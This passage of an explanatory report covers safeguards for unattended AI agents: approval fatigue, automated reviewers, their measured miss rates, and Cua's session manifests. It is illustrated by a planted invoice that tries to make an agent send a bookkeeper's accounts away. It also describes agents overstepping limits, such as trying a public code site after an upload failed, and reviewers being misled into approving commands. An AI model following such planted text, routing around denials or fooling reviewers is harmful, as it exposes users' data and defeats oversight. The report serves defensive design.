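*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a separate argument for asking less often. Every routine question uses up attention that the dangerous one will need, so beyond some point more questions mean less protection. A system that refers five hundred actions a day to a person may therefore be less safe than one that refers five, even though it seems safer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the agent makers Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government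 consultation. Microsoft's response argued for sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions.

Asking less often will not be enough, because Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The questions also have to be better. "May the agent process tonight's invoices?" covers more than "May it click here?", but it leaves out where the data may go. The bookkeeper could judge a more specific proposal, such as to read the supplier's portal, write to one folder and send nothing by email. The runtime would then have to enforce those terms, because approval of a whole run did not by itself stop the attacks in Kodathala and colleagues' tests.

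Prompts are also only one part of oversight. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. These developers also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. An earlier Anthropic analysis of Claude Code, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users ran about 20% of sessions with full automatic approval. More experienced users did so more often, but they also interrupted the agent more often. Some had evidently moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Nobody is watching an unattended run, so oversight depends on limits set beforehand and a later review, which may come too late to stop a leak.

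### One bad request among 200

Suppose a long run produces 200 prompts and only the 180th is dangerous. If the user refuses it at the late-session rate of 5%, it gets through 95% of the time. It would get through 86% of the time at the testers' overall refusal rate, 83% at the early-session rate, and 11% at the automated reviewer's rate.

A user who approved 97% of the 200 prompts would have refused six. The record would look like active oversight, even if all six refused requests were harmless and the user approved the dangerous one.

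The chance of stopping every dangerous request falls with repetition. Suppose one appears on each of three nights, and the result on one night does not affect the others. At a 5% refusal rate, the user would stop all three in about one of every 8,000 such three-night periods. The reviewer would stop all three about 70% of the time, leaving a roughly 30% chance that at least one gets through.

These figures extrapolate well beyond Anthropic's experiment. They depend on the 5% rate, measured after 50 or more prompts, still holding at the 180th, and on the request being as plainly dangerous as those tested. A bookkeeper protecting real accounts might do better, but a recipient's address with one changed letter might be harder to catch. Answering all 200 prompts at ten seconds each would take more than half an hour, and the bookkeeper would have to be awake whenever one appeared.

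## What happens when nobody is there to answer?

Suppose the agent asks to use the mail app at 2 a.m., while the bookkeeper is asleep. The runtime can hold the question until morning, refuse the action or end the run. It can also send the question to the bookkeeper's phone, rely on an approval the bookkeeper saved earlier, or let a second model decide. These choices differ in how much of the job gets done and how much the agent does without anyone's agreement.

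### Waiting, refusing and stopping

Snowflake, a data company, makes an agent called Cortex Code that can run scheduled tasks. Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends leaving approval prompts on overnight. The company acknowledges that a task will stall if it reaches a prompt, but considers this safer than automatically approving whatever a runaway agent proposes.

A stalled invoice job may have achieved nothing by morning, and its session at the supplier's portal may have expired. A late approval can also be wrong, because the file or the list of recipients may have changed between the agent's question at 2 a.m. and the bookkeeper's yes at 8 a.m. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* recommend approvals that expire (after 15 minutes, in their example) and a check just before execution that the relevant facts still hold.

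Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, operates the desktop through Cua's driver and normally asks before it clicks, types, drags or scrolls. According to Nous Research's *Computer Use*, when nobody can answer, as in scheduled runs, Hermes refuses these actions instead of waiting, unless the user has switched approvals off. The UT Austin slides state the principle as "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

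After a refusal, the agent can carry on with anything else it has permission to do. An agent that cannot click can do very little, so a scheduled Hermes run needs permissions in place beforehand. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a similar Claude Code setting, "dontAsk", which denies every call that would have triggered a prompt but still lets Claude Code read files in the working folder and run tools the user has approved in advance. The invoice job could finish under this setting if the bookkeeper had foreseen every step. If the supplier moved its downloads to a new address, that night's invoices would be missing.

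Claude Code combines waiting and refusing for one kind of command, the deletion of a critical folder such as the user's home folder. In auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code denies the command if nobody responds. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind immediately. A user who is nearby has time to intervene, and an unattended job spends up to about six minutes waiting on these prompts.

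Denying a request is also risky, because an agent that cannot do something one way may try a worse way. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. The upload failed because of an ordinary error, but a denial could lead to the same behaviour.

For this reason, some products stop an agent whose actions are repeatedly denied. In Anthropic's March 2026 design, Claude Code turned to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, or ended the process if it was running without a user interface. Anthropic has since dropped the rule about ending the process. According to its current documentation, when a run without a user interface reaches the limit, the blocked action does not run but Claude keeps working.

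Ending the process loses the rest of the job and can leave a spreadsheet half filled in. Continuing saves the harmless part of the work but gives a compromised agent more attempts, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

### Sending the question to a phone

Hermes can put approval buttons in a messaging app, and Codex can take approvals through the ChatGPT app. *Codex Computer Use and Locked Mac Remote Desktop* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, reports that users have been able to start Codex tasks, approve actions and steer the work from a phone since 14 May 2026.

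Sending the prompt to the bookkeeper's phone lets more of the job get done than waiting or refusing, if someone answers. But the run is then no longer strictly unattended, and the product still needs another way to handle the prompt once the bookkeeper falls asleep. The phone also doesn't improve the answers, since a person who skims prompts at a desk is unlikely to read them more closely during dinner.

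A phone can direct work on a distant computer only if the agent can use that computer's screen. On Windows, the owner has to leave the machine unlocked, as The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex's Computer Use* explains. Macs also had to be left unlocked, which heise calls insecure, until OpenAI introduced locked use. MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 May.

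A user has to turn on locked use. Codex then installs an authorisation plug-in, a component that Apple allows to take part in unlocking the Mac. When a task from a connected device needs an app and the screen is locked, Codex checks that the unlock request belongs to an active computer-use task. It then unlocks the Mac briefly and covers every display so that nobody in the room can see the desktop. OpenAI says other apps and local processes cannot use this route to unlock the computer.

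If Codex detects local keyboard or pointer input, it locks the Mac again and won't unlock it automatically until the user has unlocked it by hand. A cleaner who bumps the mouse at 2 a.m. would halt the invoice job until the bookkeeper came back.

These safeguards protect the Mac from someone standing in front of it. They do not help against planted text, because Codex unlocks the Mac for the same agent that has read the text. The ordinary app approvals still apply and provide protection against that. OpenAI also advises users to stay present for payments, credentials and account settings, and to avoid tasks that need secrets unless they can approve each step, which rules out much overnight bookkeeping.

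At launch, OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland from Codex's computer use, including locked use. A changelog entry reproduced in *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, records that computer use has since become available in those regions on macOS and Windows, but does not mention locked use.

### Relying on earlier approvals

To keep overnight tasks from stalling, Snowflake suggests that the user choose "Run now" once for a new task and approve the tools it needs, so that later runs proceed without prompts. This is better than guessing which tools to approve, because the bookkeeper sees which ones the job uses. But the trial run covers only one night's invoices, and the approvals still apply on a later night when an invoice contains planted instructions.

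A few of Snowflake's tools always prompt, whatever the user has already approved. One runs code inside a live web page. The company is concerned that a user might approve a harmless first use and a page visited later might exploit that approval to steal data. Another reads the clipboard, which may hold a password. A scheduled task that depends on either tool would presumably stall whenever it ran unattended.

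How much a standing approval covers depends on how the product records it. According to Nous Research, Hermes saves an approval by the type of action and whether the window is in the background or the foreground. It doesn't record the app, so "always" for background clicks would seem to cover clicks in the mail app as well as the spreadsheet.

Users also grant very broad permissions themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that pre-approved some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and that another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which it considers practically equivalent. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had a rule allowing every command beginning with "python". Such a rule keeps an overnight job from stopping for approval, but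 it also approves any program the agent might write.

### How an automated reviewer decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model answers approval prompts in the user's place. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, since the user can inspect the edits afterwards. The second model reviews the remaining, riskier actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside standing permissions known to allow arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Anthropic concedes that its list of such permissions will always be incomplete.

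When the agent opens the invoice, a scanner on Anthropic's servers first checks the text for signs of an attempt to take control of the agent. If it finds any, it adds a warning to distrust the content and keep to the user's request. The scanner does not remove the text, so the agent may still follow the planted instruction.

Suppose it does, and the agent proposes to upload the invoice data to an unfamiliar site. Before the upload runs, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning. Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allows the upload, it runs.

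If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews the same material, this time reasoning before it decides. It works out what the action would do, even if the agent has wrapped a dangerous command inside a harmless-looking script. It then compares it with more than twenty block rules, checks for exceptions and looks for evidence that the user authorised the action. An action is not authorised just because it relates to the user's goal. Under Anthropic's rules, for example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting them in bulk.

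If the second check also blocks the upload, the agent receives a denial and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. Claude Code also denies the action if no verdict arrives.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's own prose, because the agent might argue that the user had already agreed. It also does not receive tool results, because they may contain planted text. Text planted in the invoice therefore cannot influence the reviewer. The reviewer does not need the invoice in this case, because the bookkeeper asked for totals in a spreadsheet and the proposed call sends them to a stranger.

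Anthropic also tested other combinations of input, and the reviewer caught fewer overeager actions when it was given the agent's prose and the tool results as well. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

Without the tool results, the reviewer cannot tell whether an agent that cancels "job 123" found that number in a search or invented it. The problem is likely to be worse for an agent that works by clicking, because the screenshot showing what it would click on is also a tool result.

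Anthropic has since had Claude Code give the reviewer some of the missing facts, instead of taking them from anything the agent wrote. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved work, the reviewer now sees whether any unsaved work exists. It also checks whether a code upload's destination is public, private or trusted.

The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads them from the conversation at every check, so a limit can be lost if Claude Code condenses a long session and drops the message that stated it. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the runtime enforces. Overnight runs are more likely to need one than ten-minute runs.

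### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic published the design in March 2026 with results from three test sets. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the second contained 52 real overeager actions that employees had denied or someone had flagged afterwards, and the third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
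|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the system usable by cutting false blocks from about 850 to 40 in 10,000. But it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast filter had stopped, so misses roughly triple.

If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, an overnight run of 200 actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one such block. A product that stopped at the first denial would end more than half of these runs early, which is why Anthropic lets the agent try another route. An agent that made ten independent attempts to leak data would have a 44% chance of getting at least one past a reviewer that misses 5.7% of them. These figures are rough, because real attempts would resemble one another.

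Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real sessions. But it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a PR is a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic could not find a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

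Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the reviewer in a two-week pilot by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against them, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested the reviewer again, adding attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

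Part of that improvement comes from attacks Anthropic had studied. The unseen attacks are better evidence. Among those, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 7% is not comparable with the earlier 17%, because the Apollo attacks were artificial and deliberately malicious, while the 52 overeager actions came from an agent trying to help.

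Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no miss rates but lists problems that the pilot left for developers to solve. One is whether a reviewer should block a risky change when the agent writes it, before it does any harm, or when the agent runs or publishes it, when there may be few chances left to stop it. Another is how to get informed consent for a task that lasts days without constantly interrupting it.

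### The reviewers in Chrome and Codex

Google's approach in Chrome is similar to Anthropic's. Its User Alignment Critic is a separate model that checks each action after the main model has planned it. According to Parker, it decides whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action and none of the unfiltered web content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. It can veto the action and return a reason to the main model. After repeated failures, the main model can hand control back to the user, which does not solve the problem when the user is away.

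Chrome treats suspicious pages more strictly than Claude Code does. A classifier checks every page the agent sees. If it detects an attempt to redirect the agent, it blocks actions based on that content, whereas Anthropic's scanner only adds a warning. Parker gives no error rates for the critic or the classifier.

When Codex asks to do something outside its sandbox, such as use the network or visit a new website, OpenAI's Auto-review has a second agent approve or deny the request. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 9,280 inside the sandbox and 720 that went to Auto-review, all of which would otherwise have interrupted someone. Auto-review denied seven. Codex found a safer alternative to four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

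Unlike the reviewers in Claude Code and Chrome, Auto-review reads tool results. It also sees the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning, and can make read-only checks. This access helps it identify what an action will affect, but also exposes it to planted text. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial injection cases that involved running remote code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It denied 90.2% when deletions and tampering were included, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. In attack exercises, they also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

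According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. The same guide makes an exception for requests to use a new app, which still go to the user. If Codex were doing the invoice job on a locked Mac, Auto-review could approve or deny access to a new website, but a request to use the mail app would wait for the bookkeeper.

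### Can a reviewer replace a list?

Anthropic argues that an automated reviewer is safer than the way people typically handle approval prompts. Its main evidence is the experiment with paid testers. The company does not claim that the reviewer is safer than a careful person, and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Nous Research takes a different position in its guide to Hermes, which has a "smart" setting where a model helps decide on approvals. Turning on that setting leaves Cua's driver in its standard mode, because "an LLM classification cannot stand in for a reviewed manifest". Nous Research recommends a reviewed manifest for recurring jobs.

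Anthropic compares the reviewer with a tired person, while Nous Research compares it with a fixed list. A reviewer could easily do better than the person and worse than the list. An unattended job depends on how well a model can work out the limits of a task when nobody has written them down.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this with Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models. They used 128 deliberately vague tasks, such as deleting old files without specifying whose. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. They also blocked 10% to 37% of legitimate actions. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three could distinguish out-of-scope actions from legitimate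 ones.

The figures are a poor way to rank the products, because each reviewer judged different actions, those of its own agent, and Claude Code's result is based on 24 cases. They are also a harsh measure of the reviewers, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A human approver with the same information could not have known those rules either.

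Stronger models did not solve the problem. Codex's reviewer missed 77 of 84 actions on a repeat of the test, and a stronger OpenAI model missed 82. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one with a stronger model, but only because that model refused to carry out the second check and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked many more legitimate actions.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only development files belonging to a named user and project. On the same recorded actions, the miss rate fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false blocks fell to 3% or less. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

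Tool results also helped reviewers once the limits were stated. In a separate comparison using one common procedure, reviewers without the results missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only a number. Reviewers with the results missed 4%. Before the limits were stated, the results had not reduced misses overall. Knowing who owns a file is little help if the request does not say whose files the agent may delete.

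These findings support Nous Research's view that someone has to set the limits. They also show why a model may be the wrong thing to enforce them, since it can make exceptions that a runtime checking a list does not. In one run with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised and still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

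The study also has limits. Its added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were always complete and correct, while a bookkeeper's would not always be. It also included no attacker trying to influence the reviewer. And a reviewer can make judgments that a list of apps and sites does not cover, such as whether a message to an approved recipient contains data that the recipient should not have.

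OpenAI uses both methods for its own staff. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, with Auto-review also switched on. The bookkeeper could do the same on a smaller scale by listing the supplier's portal as the only allowed site, blocking email and leaving a reviewer to judge the rest.

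## How does a session manifest work?

The bookkeeper's list, which allows one portal and no email, protects an overnight job only if the runtime checks every action against it. Cua Driver, Cua's runtime, does this in its "bounded" mode.

The driver has two other modes. In "standard", the default, an agent can watch, click and type in any app without a prompt, so one that had read the planted invoice could type into the mail app at 2 a.m. A few riskier steps, such as attaching to a signed-in browser profile, need a grant. Without one they fail, because Cua never shows a dialog of its own. "Unrestricted" mode skips all of Cua's approval checks. Bounded mode requires a session manifest, which Cua calls a capability manifest.

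### Seven layers and one rule

Each call has to pass seven layers:

1. Fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on the agent targeting the driver itself.
2. The driver's built-in map of tools and their risks.
3. An administrator's policy file, if there is one.
4. The user's policy file, if there is one.
5. The permission mode.
6. The manifest.
7. For the few steps that need one, a grant given at launch or a decision by the app that embeds the driver.

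A policy file controls which tools the agent may call and with what arguments, while a manifest also controls which apps, files and sites those tools may access. The two can be used together. For example, if the agent types only invoice amounts into the spreadsheet, a policy could reject typed text that contains letters. The policy would need a similar limit on single key presses, or the agent could spell out a word one key at a time.

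The whole check fits in one rule. Suppose the agent makes a call *c* with tool *t*, and *R(c)* is the set of apps, files, origins and other resources that the call touches. Let *T* be the manifest's list of tools, *M* the resources that its entries match, *E* the time it expires and *I* the longest idle period it permits. The call runs only if:

*t* ∈ *T*, and *R(c)* ⊆ *M*, and now < *E*, and idle time < *I*, and the other six layers all allow *c*.

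Every condition must hold, so adding a layer can only remove permissions. If an agent's manifest omits the mail app, the agent cannot use it, even if an administrator permits it. Listing the app in the manifest also does not override an administrator's ban.

The rule does not refer to the task, the agent's reasons or the content of the data. But the driver has to work out *R(c)*, which is easy for a download that names its folder and hard for a click, which affects whatever is under it. Much of Cua's format deals with that difficulty.

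### Two manifests for the invoice job

The invoice job needs two manifests and two copies of the runtime, because Cua Driver will not start with a manifest that combines a list of origins with generic clicks and keystrokes. A generic click goes to a window, so in a browser it could land on the supplier's portal or the bookkeeper's email, depending on which tab is open.

Cua's browser tools avoid this by working through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, an interface for inspecting and controlling pages. *Blending the best of computer and browser use, without a Chrome extension* (Bonacci, 2026) explains that the driver first confirms that a desktop window and a browser tab are the same thing. It then gives the agent short-lived references to page items, which expire when the page navigates. The driver can therefore determine which origin a `browser_click` will affect.

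The following manifests use Cua's current format on a Mac, with invented names for the user, the portal and the spreadsheet app. The first covers the portal:

```yaml
version: 3
expires_after: 2h
idle_timeout: 15m

allow:
  tools:
    - start_session
    - list_windows
    - browser_prepare      # attach to the browser
    - browser_navigate
    - get_browser_state    # read the page
    - browser_click
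    - browser_download
    - end_session

resources:
  browser:
    origins:
      - https://portal.example.com
    profiles:
      - kind: existing_profile
  files:
    write:
      - dir: /Users/sam/Invoices
        recursive: false
  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.google.Chrome
      windows: all
      launch: false
      terminate: deny
  desktop:
    display: false
```

The second covers the spreadsheet:

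```yaml
version: 3
expires_after: 2h
idle_timeout: 15m

allow:
  tools:
    - start_session
    - launch_app
    - get_window_state     # read the window
    - click
    - type_text
    - press_key
    - hotkey               # for saving
    - end_session

resources:
  apps:
    - bundle_id: com.example.Sheets
      windows: all
      launch: true
      terminate: driver_launched
  desktop:
    display: false
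```

The portal manifest leaves out `browser_type`, because downloading an invoice takes only clicks. It also leaves out `browser_set_input_files`, which attaches local files to a web form. Cua's *All tools* lists dozens more that the job doesn't need, including one that reads the clipboard and one that runs a script of actions in a single call.

An isolated browser profile would be safer, but according to Bonacci the driver deletes it when the session ends, so the agent would start each night signed out and need the portal password. The manifest therefore permits an existing profile, which may also be signed in to the bookkeeper's bank and email accounts, and relies on the origin list to keep the agent away from them. The bookkeeper could keep a second Chrome profile signed in only to the portal, but would have to make sure the agent attached to it, because the entry in Cua's examples specifies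 only a kind of profile.

Origins have to match closely. Under the web standard, WHATWG's *Loading web pages*, `https://files.example.com` is a different origin from `https://portal.example.com`, so if the supplier serves downloads from a second host, the bookkeeper has to list that host too.

A page can also redirect the browser after a permitted click, and Cua warns that checking the address given to `browser_navigate` cannot stop this. Under the rule above, the driver should refuse the agent's next call because the tab now shows an unlisted origin, but the browser has already sent a request to the new site by then.

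For files, the driver compares full paths one folder at a time, so permission to write to `Invoices` should not extend to a folder next to it called `Invoices-old`. With `recursive: false`, the permission also excludes subfolders.

The spreadsheet manifest has no file section because one probably wouldn't help. The driver sends keystrokes to the spreadsheet app, which then writes the file with its own permissions. The bookkeeper wanted the spreadsheet saved to one folder, but the manifest can't stop the agent from choosing another in the app's save dialog, and macOS may not stop it either.

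Each app is matched by its exact identifier, not its on-screen name. The `launch` line determines whether the agent may start the app. The bookkeeper's manifest doesn't let the agent start Chrome, so the bookkeeper has to leave it open overnight. The `terminate` lines have no effect in either manifest because neither includes the tool for closing apps.

Setting `display` to false prevents the agent from capturing the full screen or clicking at a screen position. This matters most for the spreadsheet runtime, because a click could land in the browser, where that runtime has no list of origins to check. The setting also keeps an email open beside the spreadsheet out of the agent's screenshots.

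Bounded mode requires expiry and idle limits, which are optional elsewhere. Cua's examples allow eight hours in total and 30 minutes idle, which is generous for a job that downloads a few invoices.

The same model uses both runtimes, so it can carry the totals from one to the other without either runtime checking the transfer. The separation also fails if the model has a third route. Cua notes that another runtime in standard mode without a manifest could type into any window, which would bypass the origin list. A command-line tool supplied by the agent's own software would leave a similar gap, because its commands never pass through the driver.

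Limiting an agent to page-aware tools may also affect how well it works, but there is little evidence on this. Bonacci ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on browser-related tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer jobs, with and without Cua's browser tools. Across 37 pairs of runs, the average score was 0.030 with the tools and 0.004 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average model cost per task was $7.57 with the tools and $4.49 without. The agent with browser tools could still use generic clicks, so the test does not show how well an agent would work under the portal manifest.

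### Starting and stopping the job

The bookkeeper starts each runtime with three settings: the mode, the manifest's location and a flag approving the manifest. If the manifest or the approval is missing, the driver fails closed instead of starting in standard mode.

No one, including the user, can change the runtime's mode or manifest without restarting it. Earlier versions of the manifest format included a list of tools that required asking the user first. Manifests written in those versions still load, but the driver now denies every tool on the list.

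Passing the approval flag signals to the driver that somebody accepts the manifest, but a scheduled job can pass the same flag every night without anyone looking at the file. If a program altered the manifest after the bookkeeper read it, the flag alone would not reveal the change. Agent Step-Up, the design tested by Kodathala and colleagues, avoids this problem for single actions by tying each approval to a fingerprint of the exact call. With Cua, the bookkeeper should at least keep the manifests and launch settings where the agent cannot change them. Cua warns that anyone who can set the corresponding environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, controls the mode.

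Cua recommends three tests before leaving an agent alone. A permitted call should succeed without a prompt. The same tool aimed at another app, origin or path should return `bounded_resource_outside_manifest`, and an unlisted tool should return `permission_denied`. Bonacci says the browser may also show its own consent message when the driver attaches. Nobody would be there to answer it at 2 a.m., so it makes sense for the bookkeeper to watch this trial run.

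A user can stop the agent early by revoking one session or suspending the whole runtime, but neither reverses what the agent has already done. Revoking a session removes its grants and its connections to the browser. However, an agent whose manifest includes `start_session`, as both manifests here do, could apparently declare the session again. Suspending the runtime is more reliable, because every call then fails until somebody restarts it. The bookkeeper would have to suspend both runtimes to halt the invoice job.

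### One allowed call and three refusals

Suppose both runtimes are working on the night the planted invoice arrives. The agent finds the invoice on the portal and calls `browser_download`. The tool is in the portal manifest, the page belongs to the permitted origin and the file is going to the permitted folder. Neither time limit has passed, and no other layer blocks the call. The invoice downloads with the planted instructions intact, because the driver checks calls and does not filter what the agent reads.

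The agent then follows the instructions and tries to send the accounts out in three ways.

| Call | Tool in manifest? | Resource in manifest? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the invoice to the invoice folder | Yes | Yes | Runs silently |
| Navigate to `https://collect.example.net` | Yes | No | `bounded_resource_outside_manifest` |
| Launch the mail app | Yes | No | `bounded_resource_outside_manifest` |
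| Attach the accounts to a form on the portal | No | Origin only | `permission_denied` |

The portal runtime blocks the navigation because the attacker's site is not on its origin list. The spreadsheet runtime blocks the launch of the mail app, although `launch_app` itself is permitted, because the manifest lists only one app. The last attempt stays on the supplier's site but fails because the manifest does not include the tool for attaching files.

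All three refusals would happen even if the planted text had completely misled the model. They would also happen without an attack. If the supplier moved its downloads to a new host, the driver would return the same code as for the attacker's site, and the bookkeeper would have to work out in the morning which had happened. The agent can also keep working after a refusal, so it may look for a harmful action that the manifests permit.

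### How Hermes uses Cua's modes

Most people will encounter these modes through an agent product rather than Cua's command line. For example, Nous Research maps Hermes's approval settings onto these modes.

| Hermes setting | Cua mode | When the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual or "smart" approvals | Standard | During the session, in Hermes's prompts |
| Bounded, with a manifest | Bounded | Once, by reviewing the manifest |
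| "YOLO", or approvals off | Unrestricted | Once, by accepting the risk |

With the first setting, Hermes shows the approval prompts, because Cua's standard mode allows clicks and keystrokes without prompting. The bounded setting lets a scheduled run work without those prompts and without access to the whole desktop.

Hermes keeps most of the driver's strictness. If the manifest is missing or unreadable, the session fails with an error instead of switching to a weaker mode. Each bounded session gets a private runtime, so one conversation cannot change another's grants. On a Mac, Hermes checks the driver's digital signature before launching it, to guard against a substituted program. The manifest restricts the agent, but the user can override it for a session by turning on YOLO.

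Nous Research's advice is harder to follow for the browser half of the invoice job. Its guide recommends bounded mode for recurring browser automation, including work on signed-in sites, and describes manifests that list permitted origins. But according to the same guide, all browser work goes through a separate Hermes toolset, and the route that used Cua's browser tools has been removed. If so, the portal manifest would control nothing in Hermes, though the spreadsheet manifest would still apply. The bookkeeper would need to find out what limits the browser toolset has before relying on the manifest to protect the bank and email accounts.

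### Lists that ask and lists that grow

Other products keep lists that look like manifests but treat unlisted resources differently. UiPath's *Security settings reference* describes Delegate, a desktop agent whose users can mark apps and sites as trusted or blocked. Delegate uses the trusted ones without asking and never touches the blocked ones. By default, it asks before it clicks or types anywhere else. The lists also persist between jobs, so they are closer to standing grants than to a session manifest.

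Delegate can fill the blocked list by category. In UiPath's example, choosing "Banking" added 54 sites. This saves effort, but the list could easily miss a small bank. Hardy's objection to lists of forbidden file names applies here too. A manifest that permits only the supplier's portal blocks every bank, so it doesn't need a list of them.

Google's design for Chrome also limits the agent to certain origins, but a model chooses them. In what Parker calls Agent Origin Sets, the main model proposes origins for each task and a separate gating function selects the relevant ones. Like the User Alignment Critic, the gating function receives no untrusted web content.

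The design divides approved origins into read-only ones, whose pages the agent can only read, and read-writable ones, where it can also act. Chrome does not show the model frames from any other origin, such as advertisements embedded in a page. Data can therefore come only from approved origins and go only to read-writable ones.

Suppose the bookkeeper keeps the spreadsheet online and the agent has to look up an exchange rate. A manifest could make the rate site read-only and the portal and spreadsheet writable. Text planted on the rate site might still mislead the agent, but the agent could not type the accounts into a form there. But Cua's format uses one list of origins for both reading and acting. To get the same separation, the bookkeeper would have to give the rate site its own runtime, with tools for reading but not for clicking or typing.

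Chrome's origin sets can also grow during a task. When the agent tries to visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the visit is relevant before Chrome adds the origin and loads the page. In Parker's design, the same critic also checks when a page navigates to a new origin by itself. This could close the redirect gap in Cua's approach, because Chrome can hold a navigation before it happens.

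Google had implemented only part of the design when it announced it in December 2025. Parker says that the first version tracked only the read-writable set, and that Google would tune the gating after seeing how it affected real tasks. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026). In April, Bawa wrote in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (2026) that the security team was tuning its defences based on real-world use.

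In a June 2026 copy of the source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source project behind Chrome, the record attached to each task has a field for added writable origins but none for read-only ones. The code can also hide frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, which a read-only set would need, but the screenshot system that does this is off by default. The read-only half of the design had probably not shipped by then.

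The same code shows how Chrome decides whether to open a new page. It first checks an administrator's list, then a safety list supplied with the browser. If neither list decides the matter, Chrome allows a page on the current origin. For any other origin, it checks whether the site is sensitive and, if so, asks the user. It then checks whether the task already has permission for that origin. If the origin is still unresolved, Chrome can ask Google's server or the user to confirm it.

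That final step is off by default, so Chrome allows the new origin. Also by default, a request from the agent can implicitly add an origin to the permitted set. In a trial setting that Chromium calls a "dark launch", Chrome queries the server about a new origin but only logs the reply.

Chrome may behave differently for users than these defaults suggest, because Google can change such settings in released versions of the browser, and its servers may check an origin before the instruction reaches the browser. But the defaults do show that we can't conclude Chrome refuses unfamiliar sites just because it has origin gating.

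If an administrator explicitly allows a site, Chrome lets the navigation proceed without the later checks, including the one for sensitive sites, whereas in Cua an action allowed by one layer must still pass the others. Administrators can set these lists through policies, which come closest to a fixed manifest. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* describes these policies but says that auto browse is not yet available to managed users.

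A list that a model can extend suits tasks whose sites nobody can predict, such as comparing prices across shops. It could also keep the invoice job running if the supplier moved its downloads. But the gating function has to judge whether an unfamiliar origin belongs to the task, and a compromised agent could propose one whose name resembles the supplier's. The reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested did badly at a similar judgement when the request didn't state its limits. The invoice job uses the same portal every night, so the bookkeeper can decide in advance which origins to allow, though a run will occasionally fail when the supplier changes its site.

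## What can a prompt-injected agent still do inside its manifest?

The planted invoice prompted three attempts to send the accounts away, and the two manifests blocked all of them by limiting tools, apps and sites. Neither manifest describes the bookkeeper's task, so an agent misled by planted text can still do anything the two manifests allow.

### Counting the routes a manifest removes

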